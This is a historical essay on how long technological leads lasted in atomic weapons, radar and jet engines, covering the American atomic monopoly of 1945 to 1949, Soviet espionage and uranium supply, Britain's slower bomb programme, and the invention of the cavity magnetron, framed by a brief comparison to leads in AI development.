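# How long technological monopolies lasted in nuclear weapons, radar and jet engines

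## What a technological monopoly is and how to time one

A technological monopoly is a period in which only one state or firm has a working version of a technology. The best-known military case began on 16 July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb at the Trinity test in New Mexico, and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own in Kazakhstan. No country had as clear a monopoly on radar or the jet engine, which emerged in the same years. Several countries developed radar in parallel during the 1930s, and Germany and Britain both had jet aircraft in service before the war in Europe ended. The leaders had better radar sets and engines than their rivals for a time, and some of them gave the technology to an ally or sold it.

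A *lead* is the time by which one party is ahead of its nearest rival, whether or not the rival already has a weaker version. The American atomic monopoly ended in August 1949, but the lead in atomic weapons continued for years afterwards, and the lead in number of bombs grew.

People who study artificial intelligence ask about these old leads because, if the methods behind AI change, one developer may for a while be alone in having working systems of a new kind. That is a larger advantage than a slightly better score on the same tests. The length of this *paradigm lead* is the time the developer would have to act before others follow. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin compares American guesses about the Soviet bomb with present guesses about artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can do). Most of the Americans guessed wrong, even though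 he thinks they had a much easier task, because they were watching one adversary and one technology whose details they already knew.

### Terms

The measured length of a technological lead depends on the *clock*, the two events chosen to mark the lead's start and end. For the bomb, the usual clock runs from the first country's first test to a rival's first test.

When a rival copies a device, the interval to measure is the *imitation lag*, the time from when the rival first learns of or obtains the device to when it has its own working copy in service. In 1944, for example, several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet government kept them. Soviet engineers copied the aircraft as the Tu-4, which first flew in May 1947 and was entering service in large numbers by 1949. The first flight came in under three years, but a prototype is not usable in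 combat, so the imitation lag was about five years.

A *feasibility proof* is public evidence that a technology works, which may not show rivals how to build it. After Hiroshima, governments knew that a fission bomb could work, so they could spend money on one with far less fear of wasting it.

*Know-how*, or tacit knowledge, is skill that people learn by practice and cannot get from drawings, samples or papers. Soviet plutonium production is an example. Chernyshev (2025), in *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project*, puts the increase from the tiny quantities scientists first studied in the laboratory to the output of the factory they then built at a factor of ten billion. A stolen drawing of a bomb is little help with that step. Know-how spreads mostly when people move, which is one reason the Soviet project employed some 250 German specialists.

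A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will go. It can be very small. In 1945, as Gordin points out, forecasters had only two attempts at an atomic bomb to reason from. The Americans had succeeded in three and a half years, and the Germans had failed.

### How the three technologies work

In a fission bomb, a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. The designer has to bring enough material together, quickly enough, that the chain reaction runs through a good part of it before the explosion blows it apart. It is harder to get the *fissile material*, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every fission bomb needs. The early bombs used only uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and uranium-235 makes up just 0.71% of natural uranium, according to Chernyshev.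 The rest is almost all uranium-238, which has the same chemistry, so a plant has to separate the two by their very small difference in mass. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a reactor has to make it by exposing uranium-238 to neutrons, and a chemical plant must then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a history written for the US Air Force Academy, says one Soviet bomb needed about 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium or 5 kg of plutonium. Even with perfect separation, 15 kg of uranium-235 would take some two tonnes of natural uranium. Making plutonium took even more material. The first Soviet production reactor held 150 tons of uranium and over 1,000 tons of graphite, and the graphite had to be almost free of boron, which absorbs neutrons. Getting fissile material is therefore a separate obstacle from designing the bomb, and spying helps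 much less with it.

Radar sends out pulses of radio waves and times the echo. An echo that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from an object 150 km away. To find the direction as well, the set needs a narrow beam, and the width of a beam depends on the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. An antenna one metre across gives a beam of about seven degrees at a wavelength of ten centimetres. At a metre and a half, the wavelength of many early sets, the same beam would need an antenna 15 metres across, which no night fighter could carry. The strength of the echo matters too. In the simplest case, where one antenna both sends and receives, it is

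E = P A² σ / (4π λ² R⁴)

where E is the power of the echo, P the power of the transmitter, A the effective area of the antenna, σ the apparent size of the target, λ the wavelength and R the distance. The fourth power of R makes range expensive, because a radar that is to see twice as far needs sixteen times the transmitter power. With the antenna and the power unchanged, a cut in wavelength from 150 cm to 10 cm multiplies the echo by 225 and the range by nearly four. Real sets gained less, partly because early receivers for short waves were noisier. But the main difficulty lay in the transmitter, since ordinary radio valves produced very little power at such short wavelengths. The *cavity magnetron* is the valve that gave radar high power at wavelengths of about ten centimetres.

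In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas drives a turbine. The turbine turns the compressor through a shaft, and the remaining energy leaves as the exhaust jet that pushes the aircraft. Hotter gas leaves more energy for the jet, so designers want to run the engine as hot as the turbine can withstand. A piston engine reaches its highest temperatures only for an instant in each cycle and takes in cool air between burns, but turbine blades sit in the hot stream continuously. They also spin thousands of times a minute, which pulls them outward with great force. Metal under that load at red heat slowly stretches, which engineers call creep, until the blade touches the casing or snaps. The engine therefore depends on alloys, mostly of nickel and chromium, that stay strong when hot, and on people who can shape and treat them properly. A rival who captured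 an engine could copy the shapes of the parts and have a chemist work out the composition of the blades, but would still not know the exact heat treatment or how the factory avoided flaws.

### Choosing the clock

From first test to first test, the American atomic monopoly lasted four years, one month and 13 days. That figure looks exact because both tests have a date, but the start of a project is harder to date. Chernyshev, who works at the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, writes as a patriot, though his dates are ordinary archival ones. He takes Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt of 2 August 1939 as the beginning of the American project, which was ten years and 27 days before the Soviet test. Gordin's three and a half years of American work imply a start at the beginning of 1942, a little over seven and a half years before the Soviet test. Both intervals include years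 when nobody had a bomb, so they measure the whole contest and overstate the time in which the United States could have used its advantage.

The Soviet project also has more than one possible start date. Stalin signed an order to resume work on uranium on 28 September 1942, and on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet government created a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria to run the whole effort. The Soviet bomb took almost seven years from the order but four years and nine days from the creation of the committee, only about half a year longer than the American bomb took on Gordin's count. Both dates are defensible, so the choice between them can make the Soviet programme look slow or fast. *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001) uses a starting point that both countries shared, the discovery of fission. The Americans had bombs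 six and a half years after the discovery, and the Soviet test followed four years later.

The end of the clock is just as open. Gordin complains that most American forecasters of the 1940s never said what they meant by a Soviet bomb, and he lists six things they might have meant:

- the basic information on how to make one
- a working reactor
- a production process for the nuclear fuel
- a first test
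- a sizeable stockpile
- an aircraft or other system able to strike the American heartland

The end date of the American nuclear monopoly moves by more than ten years depending on which milestone marks it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons*, Soviet spies gave detailed information to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, in 1944 and early 1945, so the monopoly on information ended before the Trinity test. A Soviet reactor ran in December 1946, and a plant to extract plutonium opened in December 1948.

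The first test did not give the Soviet armed forces a weapon. Chernyshev puts the Soviet stock of plutonium at the end of 1949 at 19 kg, enough for three bombs at Shamberg's figure of 5 kg each. Shamberg adds that the first series-built bombs, made in 1950, never reached the armed forces, and that the design bureau that made them took them apart and stored them. By 1953, on his figures, the Soviet Union had about 100 nuclear charges against 1,169 American ones. If a usable stockpile means about 100 charges, the monopoly lasted about eight years. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament group CNDP, gives the Soviet Union one warhead in 1949, five in 1950, 25 in 1951, 50 in 1952 and 120 in 1953. If 25 bombs are enough to deter an attack, the monopoly lasted about six years. It lasted longer than eight if the Soviet Union also needed a way to deliver its weapons.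 Chernyshev writes that in the mid-1950s it still had no means of carrying thermonuclear warheads to American territory. The Tu-4 could have reached Chicago or Los Angeles, but only on a one-way flight.

The same test of usefulness should apply to the Americans, whose early stockpile was small. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists two bombs in 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Chernyshev and CNDP both give higher numbers, 32 for 1947 and 235 for 1949, and their figures match so exactly that they probably share a source. The Department's count deserves more weight because it comes from the American government. It also fits better with the amount of plutonium American reactors had made by the end of 1949. That was roughly 950 kg, enough for 190 bombs at 5 kg each, although some American bombs by then used uranium too.

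A fairer way to time a monopoly is to compare when each side reached the same milestone. The table uses Chernyshev's dates for the launches, the Department of Energy's count of American bombs and CNDP's estimates of Soviet ones.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of the project | 2 August 1939 | 28 September 1942 | 3 years, 2 months |
| First reactor | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 4 years, 23 days |
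| First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years, 1 month, 13 days |
| About 50 bombs | 1948 | 1952 | about 4 years |
| About 850 bombs | 1952 | 1958 | about 6 years |

The gap between the American and Soviet programs stays close to four years from the first reactor to the fiftieth bomb, which is some reason to trust the usual figure, since it does not depend on the date of the first test alone. The rows for bombs are rougher than the others because they use yearly totals and, on the Soviet side, outside estimates. Still, the six-year gap at 850 bombs is too large to be a rounding error. The American lead in mass production was still widening nine years after the monopoly ended.

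Radar and jet engines have no event as easy to date as a nuclear test. A radar set or an engine comes into use gradually, from bench model to prototype to squadron, and rivals often had a cruder version all along. Monopolies in these two technologies therefore have to be timed for something narrower, such as a particular valve or engine, usually from the day a rival obtained one to the day the rival's own copy entered service.

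## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The Soviet Union had been working on an atomic bomb for nearly three years when the United States tested one, but for most of that time very few people were doing the work. The effort started with the findings of the MAUD committee, which Soviet agents in London stole in the autumn of 1941. The committee, a group of British physicists, had concluded that a uranium bomb was possible and might be ready in two or three years. Moscow did nothing with the findings for months. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, says this was because the German army was approaching Moscow and because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap when the material from his British agents looked too good. Shamberg adds that Stalin took the early reports for a trick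 to make him waste resources he needed for the war.

Allied secrecy also gave the Soviets a clue. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the research had become military and wrote to Stalin to say so. An intelligence officer, Leonid Kvasnikov, noticed the same gap and asked his stations abroad to find the laboratories. Shamberg doubts that Flerov's letter decided anything by itself. Stalin ordered work on uranium to resume in September 1942, about a year after the first good intelligence reached Moscow.

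### The Soviet programme by date

On 27 November 1942 the State Defence Committee, which ran the Soviet war effort, told the ministry for non-ferrous metals to start mining uranium. The Tabashar mine in Tajikistan began work the next year with a target of four tons of uranium salts a year. At that rate, mining the 150 tons of uranium in the first Soviet plutonium reactor would have taken nearly forty years, even counting the salts as pure metal.

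The committee formally set up the atomic project on 11 February 1943, with Kurchatov in charge of the science. He was reluctant because he doubted a bomb could be ready in time for the war. At the end of April 1944 his Moscow laboratory employed 74 people, only 25 of them scientists. Holloway estimates that the whole project had about a thousand people, perhaps fewer, in early 1945. That May, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for more staff, but only another 400 for the laboratory.

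After Hiroshima the bomb became the Soviet state's first priority. The new Special Committee, whose members included the head of state planning, could give binding orders to any ministry, and Beria could use prison labour. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. A weapons laboratory opened that spring at Sarov under the physicist Yulii Khariton, and Kurchatov aimed to have a bomb in 1947.

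He missed that date by two years. The first Soviet reactor, a small experimental one in Moscow, started on 25 December 1946. The first plutonium reactor, in the Urals, started in June 1948, and the plant that extracted the plutonium from its fuel opened in December. Beria had to write to Stalin that the project would miss its deadlines. The test took place at Semipalatinsk on 29 August 1949, well behind the Soviet government's schedule, though Americans thought it had come alarmingly early.

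The Soviet Union did not announce the test because it did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. According to Burr (2009), an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters on 3 September. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. President Truman announced the Soviet explosion on 23 September. The detection system had been running routinely only since that spring. If the Soviet Union had tested in 1947, as it originally planned, the United States might well have missed the test and gone on believing it had a monopoly.

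Plutonium production delayed the Soviet project longest. The plutonium reactor started almost three years after the Special Committee was founded, and only fourteen months before the test. It then gave trouble, and Holloway recalls that the engineers had to close it for a year. That seems too long, because the reactor had to make the bomb's plutonium within those fourteen months. Uranium enrichment went worse and yielded no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says the first Soviet bomb would have used uranium if enrichment had worked sooner.

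The Soviet Union took only about three weeks longer than the United States to get from first reactor to first test, so nearly all of the four-year gap between their first tests already existed when the first Soviet reactor started. The war caused part of the gap, because Kurchatov could not get people or materials while the army needed them. After August 1945 he could have almost anyone he wanted, but he still had very little uranium.

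### The uranium monopoly

In August 1945 the Soviet government had never prospected properly for uranium and did not know where its supply would come from. Its geologists knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and of the old Jáchymov mine in Czechoslovakia, which would not produce much. The United States had ore from the Belgian Congo, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to prevent the Soviet Union from getting that ore or any other country's.

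Groves worked through the Combined Development Trust, which the United States and Britain formed in 1944 to buy up mineral rights to uranium and thorium around the world. A reactor can turn thorium into another material that undergoes fission. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves paired the Trust with an intelligence operation that surveyed the world's deposits. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through his personal bank account. In 1945 the Trust persuaded the Belgian government to grant it exclusive rights.

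In December 1945, Groves estimated that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. The estimate appears in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (Groves, 1945), a secret letter to the Anglo-American committee that oversaw the Trust. Gordin gives this as 97% of the world's known uranium, a stronger claim, since Groves was counting only the output of working mines. His figures for the rest of the world's ore were much less favorable to the Trust. Of the large low-grade deposits that companies could soon develop commercially, the British Empire had 60%, in South Africa, and Sweden had 40%. Of the low-grade ore that might come into use in ten years or more, regardless of cost, the Trust's countries had only 35%, while Russia and Argentina had 65%.

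Groves knew this was a weak point. He wrote that Russian ore was far inferior and that the Russians could probably not use it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Seven weeks later Stalin told Kurchatov to disregard costs. Groves also warned that the Trust could never control all the world's uranium, and that his numbers were rough.

The Soviet Union first eased its uranium shortage with oxide from Germany. In May 1945 a Soviet mission that included Khariton went to look for what remained of the German atomic project. American troops had already removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from territory that was due to pass to Soviet occupation, but Khariton and a colleague, Isaak Kikoin, found another 100 tons hidden in the town of Neustadt and shipped it home. Groves assumed in his letter that an atomic project needed at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, so the Soviet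 project had roughly that minimum before the letter went out. Khariton later told Holloway that Kurchatov reckoned the find had saved a year in building the first reactor. However, 100 tons of oxide contains some 85 tons of uranium, a little over half of what the plutonium reactor needed.

The larger source turned up in 1946 in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the border between Saxony and Czechoslovakia. The German side lay inside the Soviet occupation zone, where the Trust could not buy ore. Groves's letter had named China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa as places where prospectors might still find uranium, but it did not mention Germany. Most of the uranium for the early Soviet programme came from Eastern Europe. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people in the whole atomic project, with about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and over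 100,000 more prospecting and mining inside the Soviet Union. Two years after the first Soviet test, about half the people in the project were still working on the supply of ore.

It is hard to say how long the Trust delayed the Soviet bomb. Gordin ranks the uranium shortage, along with weak heavy industry, among the things that slowed the Soviet builders most. But the Trust did not cause the whole shortage, since the Soviet Union had neglected its own deposits, and the Soviets had a large new source within about a year of Hiroshima. That suggests the lack of ore delayed them by something like a year, and perhaps nearer two if the 100 tons had not turned up and Kurchatov's reckoning was right. Groves had assumed that uranium was rare, but it proved fairly common once governments paid people to look for it, so the monopoly on ore was always going to be shorter than it appeared.

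American analysts went on treating ore as the limit on Soviet bombs. Arneson (1949), a State Department official, forwarded a July 1949 estimate which assumed that the Soviet Union would get twice as much plutonium from its reactor fuel as the Americans had so far. He thought its shortage of uranium would make it willing to take the extra risk, and that without the higher yield its largest possible stockpile might be half the size. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, from 1948, had already raised the figure for Soviet uranium reserves. It still put the maximum at 50 bombs in 1955, and only if the first was complete by 1950. By CNDP's count, the Soviet Union reached 50 in 1952.

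### What the spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to America with the British scientific mission. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. That August he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and he stayed until June 1946. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study compiled by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy after his conviction, reports that he had full access to information on gaseous diffusion and bomb design and sent Moscow extensive written data on both.

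From Los Alamos he passed on a fairly detailed account of the plutonium bomb and of how plutonium behaves. The information about plutonium's behavior was new to Soviet scientists, who had no plutonium to study. They based their first bomb on the American one. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy it because they were under pressure to be quick.

Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, approached Soviet intelligence in November 1944. The public did not learn he had been a spy until the 1990s, when the American government released its decrypts of Soviet cables. The US Department of Energy's online history, OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), describes his reports as less detailed than Fuchs's but useful as a supplement and a check. Because Beria readily suspected deception, a second source was probably valuable to Moscow beyond the new facts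 it supplied.

Other spies passed on smaller pieces of information. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, supplied sketches and descriptions of what his workshop made. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada who had visited the Chicago laboratory that worked on reactors, reported to Soviet intelligence in February 1945. The list of known spies may still be incomplete. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported that Oscar Seborer had also passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946.

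The same security system worked against Germany and Japan, neither of which got a spy into the project. The difference was whom each country could recruit. Most of the Soviet sources were volunteers who believed in communism, and Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know about one another. The department's historians think it very unlikely that anyone could have kept them all out.

Kurchatov could not use the information freely because he could not reveal its source. He shared some of it with Khariton and otherwise gave directions that his staff attributed to remarkable intuition. Many of them believed that another Soviet group had worked on the same problems. They still had to repeat the experiments and calculations, because nobody could cite an American source as proof. Kurchatov wrote to the official Mikhail Pervukhin that the material provided "very important guidelines for our research"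 (quoted in Carnegie Corporation 1995). Good guidelines save a laboratory from dead ends, but the time saved is much less than the whole time Los Alamos had spent.

### How much time the spying saved

Most published estimates of how far espionage advanced the Soviet programme fall between one and two years. The earliest one with stated reasoning came from the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. They concluded in 1951 that Fuchs, Greenglass, May and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked in Canada, had advanced the programme by at least 18 months. They reasoned that if the United States had known early in the Second World War what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further on by 1951.

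That is a poor stand-in for the Soviet case, because the American project had ore, industry and money and could have used better information at once, while the Soviet project in 1945 had information but no uranium. The committee also counted everything the four men knew, whether or not it helped with the first bomb. Much of Fuchs's material concerned enrichment, a process that produced nothing usable for the Soviet Union until 1951. Pontecorvo fled to the Soviet Union in September 1950, a year after the test. The committee's staff conceded that he might not have passed on any secrets before then, though the Energy Department's historians say that he did. On the other hand, the committee's public study left out Hall.

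Most later estimates of how much spying hastened the Soviet bomb lead back to Holloway. The Energy Department's historians write that spying "probably hastened by at least 12-18 months" the Soviet bomb, citing Holloway's book and one that Christopher Andrew wrote with the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin. Burr gives a year or two and cites Holloway. The Carnegie Corporation reports Holloway's own view more loosely, as months or even years. A newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists gives about two years "according to some estimates", without saying whose. The agreement among these figures therefore adds little support for Holloway's judgement. His judgement is the best available because he bases it on Soviet documents and interviews with the scientists, but no source gives a calculation.

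A nuclear test needs both a design and fissile material, so it has to wait for whichever comes last. Getting the design early through spying therefore saves roughly the time between the date the material is ready and the later date when the designers would have finished without stolen information. It saves nothing if they would have finished before the material was ready. The Soviet plutonium was ready in the summer of 1949. For spying to have saved 12 to 18 months on the design alone, unaided Soviet designers would have had to finish between the summer of 1950 and early 1951.

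Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb 27 months later. A Soviet laboratory that started in the spring of 1946 and worked at that pace would have had a design by the middle of 1948, a year before the plutonium was ready, so the spies would have saved no time. At half the American pace it would have finished in the autumn of 1950, and the spies would have saved about 14 months. The usual estimates therefore amount to a guess that Soviet designers on their own would have been about half as fast as Los Alamos. That is believable but not obvious, because the Soviet physicists were strong. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that judged them "far from starting" at scratch in 1945. Holloway also thinks they could have managed without the intelligence, only more slowly.

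The uranium shortage weakens the case that espionage saved the Soviet Union a lot of time, but part of the design work could not begin without plutonium to measure. In the summer of 1944 Los Alamos discovered from its first reactor-made samples that plutonium would not work in the design it had planned, and it needed another year to produce a different one. Fuchs told the Soviet Union about this problem before it had any reactor. Without him, Khariton's team might have discovered it only when their own plutonium arrived, around the beginning of 1949. A year of redesign at the American pace would have delayed the test by about five months, to early 1950. At half that pace, the delay would have been about seventeen months, to early 1951. Small samples from the experimental reactor might have warned the team sooner, which would make the saving smaller.

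Early information let the designers work while they waited for the reactor instead of starting after it, so a stolen design could save time even when the material was late. A saving of about a year is easier to defend than one of two years, which would require spying to have sped up plutonium production as well. Spying may have done so to some extent, since May knew a good deal about reactors and Soviet records show another source, a physicist codenamed MAR, who moved to the Hanford plutonium works in October 1943. Nobody has measured what their reports were worth, and the reports did not prevent the Soviet plutonium reactor from breaking down.

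All of these figures also assume that nothing else would have changed. If the Soviet Union had received no intelligence, it might not have set up Kurchatov's laboratory in 1943. But it would still have known about Hiroshima, and because its project was so small in 1945, it would have lost mostly a trained team and a head start in physics.

### Britain as a comparison

Britain had better access to the Manhattan Project than the Soviet Union got through its spies, but it tested a bomb three years after the Soviet Union did. British scientists began sharing what they knew with the Americans in 1940, and they were ahead in 1941, when the MAUD report persuaded Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt that the work was worth pursuing. Turchetti (2020), in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*, traces what followed. The US Army took over the project in 1942 and restricted the exchange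 of information, Churchill complained, and British and American negotiators worked out a new agreement in time for the Quebec conference of August 1943. One obstacle was that American firms, which hoped to profit from atomic energy, distrusted the British negotiator, Wallace Akers, because of his ties to the chemical company ICI. Negotiations went more smoothly after London replaced him.

British physicists worked at Los Alamos until after the war. In August 1946 the McMahon Act, an American law on atomic energy, cut off the exchange of information. Two years earlier, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two leading American science administrators, had proposed sharing scientific knowledge internationally to make the atomic bomb less dangerous to peace.

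The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952. The test came seven years and two and a half months after Trinity, while the Soviet Union had taken just over four years. The men in charge of the British programme had seen the American work at first hand. Fuchs, who also helped the Soviet programme, was one of the scientists who assisted them. He ran theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research laboratory, from 1946 until his arrest in early 1950.

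The table counts from each country's first reactor and rounds to the nearest month.

| Interval | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor to first plutonium reactor | 22 months | 18 months | 38 months |
| First plutonium reactor to first test | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| First reactor to first test | 31 months | 32 months | 62 months |

Britain took twice as long as either of the others because of the time it needed to make plutonium. Its first plutonium reactor, at Windscale in north-west England, started only in October 1950. Britain had also ended the war without a stock of ore. In July 1945 the wartime partners had agreed to send all uranium reaching the Trust to the United States for weapons while the war lasted. The State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records the British complaint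 that this left their country with no reserve.

Britain was short of money, had no leader who could override every other claim on steel and labour as Stalin did, and could rely on an American ally in the meantime, so its extra three years cannot be attributed to any one cause. But they are evidence against the idea that rivals mainly lacked knowledge of the design. The British had plenty of that knowledge, as well as know-how that Soviet scientists could not get from Fuchs's papers, but they lacked plutonium and a government in a hurry to make it.

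### The American stockpile

For most of the monopoly the United States had very few bombs. The table shows the Department of Energy's count of the American stockpile alongside the state of the Soviet programme in the same year.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | No assured supply of uranium |
| 1946 | 9 | First experimental reactor |
| 1947 | 13 | First target date missed |
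| 1948 | 50 | Plutonium reactor and extraction plant |
| 1949 | 170 | First test |

The American arsenal stayed in single figures or the low teens until 1948. It grew by 120 bombs in 1949, about 70% of the total for that year. If a usable arsenal requires 50 bombs, the United States was the only country with one for between one and two years before the Soviet test. A lower threshold would lengthen that period, and two bombs were enough to matter in August 1945, although Japan was close to defeat by then.

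Even the later totals might not have been enough to win a war with the Soviet Union. Holloway recalls seeing a report of a study by the Sarov weapons laboratory, based on official American figures. The study concluded that about 1,000 fission bombs in 1953 would not have given the United States victory, but that its much more powerful thermonuclear stockpile of 1957 could have destroyed the Soviet Union. Holloway was describing the report from memory, and a Russian weapons laboratory is not a neutral source. But if 1,000 bombs were too few in 1953, the 50 of 1948 were too few as well.

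According to Turchetti, Truman's government hoped to use the bomb as a diplomatic threat. Secretary of State James Byrnes thought it would put pressure on Moscow. Stalin expected this pressure and decided not to give way. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves. He also saw the Americans sending their army home, and he expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin while the United States was still the only nuclear power, though he took care to stop short of war.

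Some evidence suggests that the monopoly restrained Stalin more than he let on. Burr argues that having a bomb emboldened him to approve the North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1950, and cites research that found him more confident in the communist bloc's strength by then. The bomb was only one reason for that confidence, since the communists had also won the civil war in China in 1949. It still added little to Soviet military strength. Burr puts the Soviet arsenal at only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951, well below CNDP's figure of 25 warheads for that year, and dates production in quantity from 1953. Before then, in April 1950, the American policy paper NSC 68 called for a huge rise in military spending to offset the Soviet bomb, the reaction Stalin had hoped to avoid by keeping the test secret.

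## Radar and the cavity magnetron

No country ever had a monopoly on radar. Britain, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, France, Italy and the Netherlands developed it independently between about 1934 and 1939, most of them in secret. The idea was easy to arrive at. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) describes how several engineers working on short-wave radio noticed that ships and aircraft reflected their signals. Governments then only had to recognize the military use of this effect.

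Britain started work on radar after Germany and the United States. Its programme began in February 1935 with a memorandum by the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013) lists trials for the German navy in 1933 and an American army engineer's detection of ships entering New York Bay in August 1934. A French company fitted an obstacle detector to the liner *Normandie* in 1935, and its inventor, Henri Gutton, patented it, so France did not keep the idea secret.

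By September 1939, however, Britain had a working air-defence system built round its radar. According to Redhead's *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (2001), the Chain Home stations on the south and east coasts could detect an aircraft flying at 15,000 feet from about 150 miles away. The sets were crude, using wavelengths of 10 to 13 metres, far too long for a narrow beam, while the German navy's Seetakt radar worked at 80 cm. Britain's advantage was its system for using the echoes. Operators telephoned their sightings to a central room, staff compared reports from neighbouring stations, and controllers radioed fighter pilots where to go. The Royal Society's *Tracking radar* (2019) credits the network with a crucial role in the Battle of Britain. A rival could not have copied it from a captured set, because most of it consisted of telephone lines, procedures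 and trained people.

### The high-power magnetron

Britain's one clear technical lead in radar was a valve, the cavity magnetron. Aircraft could not carry Chain Home's masts, and the British airborne sets of 1939, which worked at a wavelength of 1.5 metres, had beams so wide that they also reached the ground. The ground echo hid any aircraft farther away than the set's own height, so a night fighter at 3,000 metres could detect no aircraft beyond 3 km. A shorter wavelength would narrow the beam, and the Admiralty asked the physics department at Birmingham University, under Mark Oliphant, for a source of about one kilowatt at ten centimetres.

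Oliphant's group worked on the klystron, a recent American invention. Two members of the group, John Randall and Henry Boot, returned from a radar station to find the interesting jobs taken. They needed something to test the detectors they were trying to build, so they turned to the magnetron, which most researchers considered erratic and weak. In one afternoon in November 1939 they worked out the basic design of a new kind of magnetron.

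In any magnetron, a hot cathode runs down the middle of a metal cylinder, and a voltage pulls electrons outwards. A magnetic field along the axis bends their paths so that they circle the cathode. Randall and Boot used a thick copper block as the cylinder and drilled six holes around the central one, each joined to it by a slot. As the electrons sweep past the slots, they set up oscillations in the holes, much as air makes a whistle sound, and the size of the holes fixes the wavelength. Holes about 1.2 cm across gave waves of just under 10 cm. The block was also the outer wall of the vacuum, so it was easy to cool and the poles of the magnet could sit close together.

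On 21 February 1940 the first cavity magnetron produced about 400 watts, although its joints were sealed with wax and a pump had to run constantly to keep the vacuum. Engineers at the General Electric Company (GEC) in Wembley, led by Eric Megaw, turned it into a device that an aircraft could carry. They sealed the tube, ran it in short pulses at very high voltage, and replaced the thin filament with a thick cathode coated in oxide. The idea for the cathode came from France. Maurice Ponte, who ran the laboratory where Gutton worked, brought samples of a magnetron with such a cathode to Wembley in early May 1940, weeks before Paris fell, but the British did not tell him about their own magnetron.

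GEC's magnetrons gave about 10 kilowatts by August and 100 by September. Most practical magnetrons before the war gave around 10 watts, according to a lecture published by the IET, the British engineering institution. A thousandfold increase in power multiplies a radar's range by more than five.

### Earlier magnetrons in the Soviet Union and Japan

Randall and Boot were almost certainly unaware that others had built cavity magnetrons before them. In Leningrad in 1936 and 1937, N. F. Alekseev and D. D. Malairov got 300 watts at nine centimetres from a four-cavity magnetron. They published the design in an open Soviet journal in April 1940, two months after the Birmingham test. In Japan, Shigeru Nakajima had reached 500 watts at ten centimetres by April 1939. When he saw an early British magnetron in a London museum in 1953, he could not at first tell it from his own. An engineer at Bell Laboratories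 in America had patented a cavity design in 1934, and an engineer at the German firm Telefunken had patented another in 1935.

The Soviet device's cathode burned out at higher power, and the device worked only inside a chamber that had to be pumped continuously to maintain a vacuum. Nobody developed it into a practical device, as GEC did with the Birmingham valve. AirVectors, an aviation history website, blames official indifference and the arrest of radar engineers, and points out that a government as secretive as Stalin's would not have allowed the paper to be published if anyone in charge had thought it important. The Soviet Union began using cavity magnetrons only after the Western Allies had them in wide service.

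Japan did use its magnetron in the war. ARMMS's *Summary of Magnetron Development* mentions a version that produced pulses of about 6 kilowatts and was used in a naval radar on a few large ships and submarines. In 1941 the Japan Radio Company also built an all-metal prototype with a permanent magnet, very like the British one. The company never made many because it lacked magnet material and factory space.

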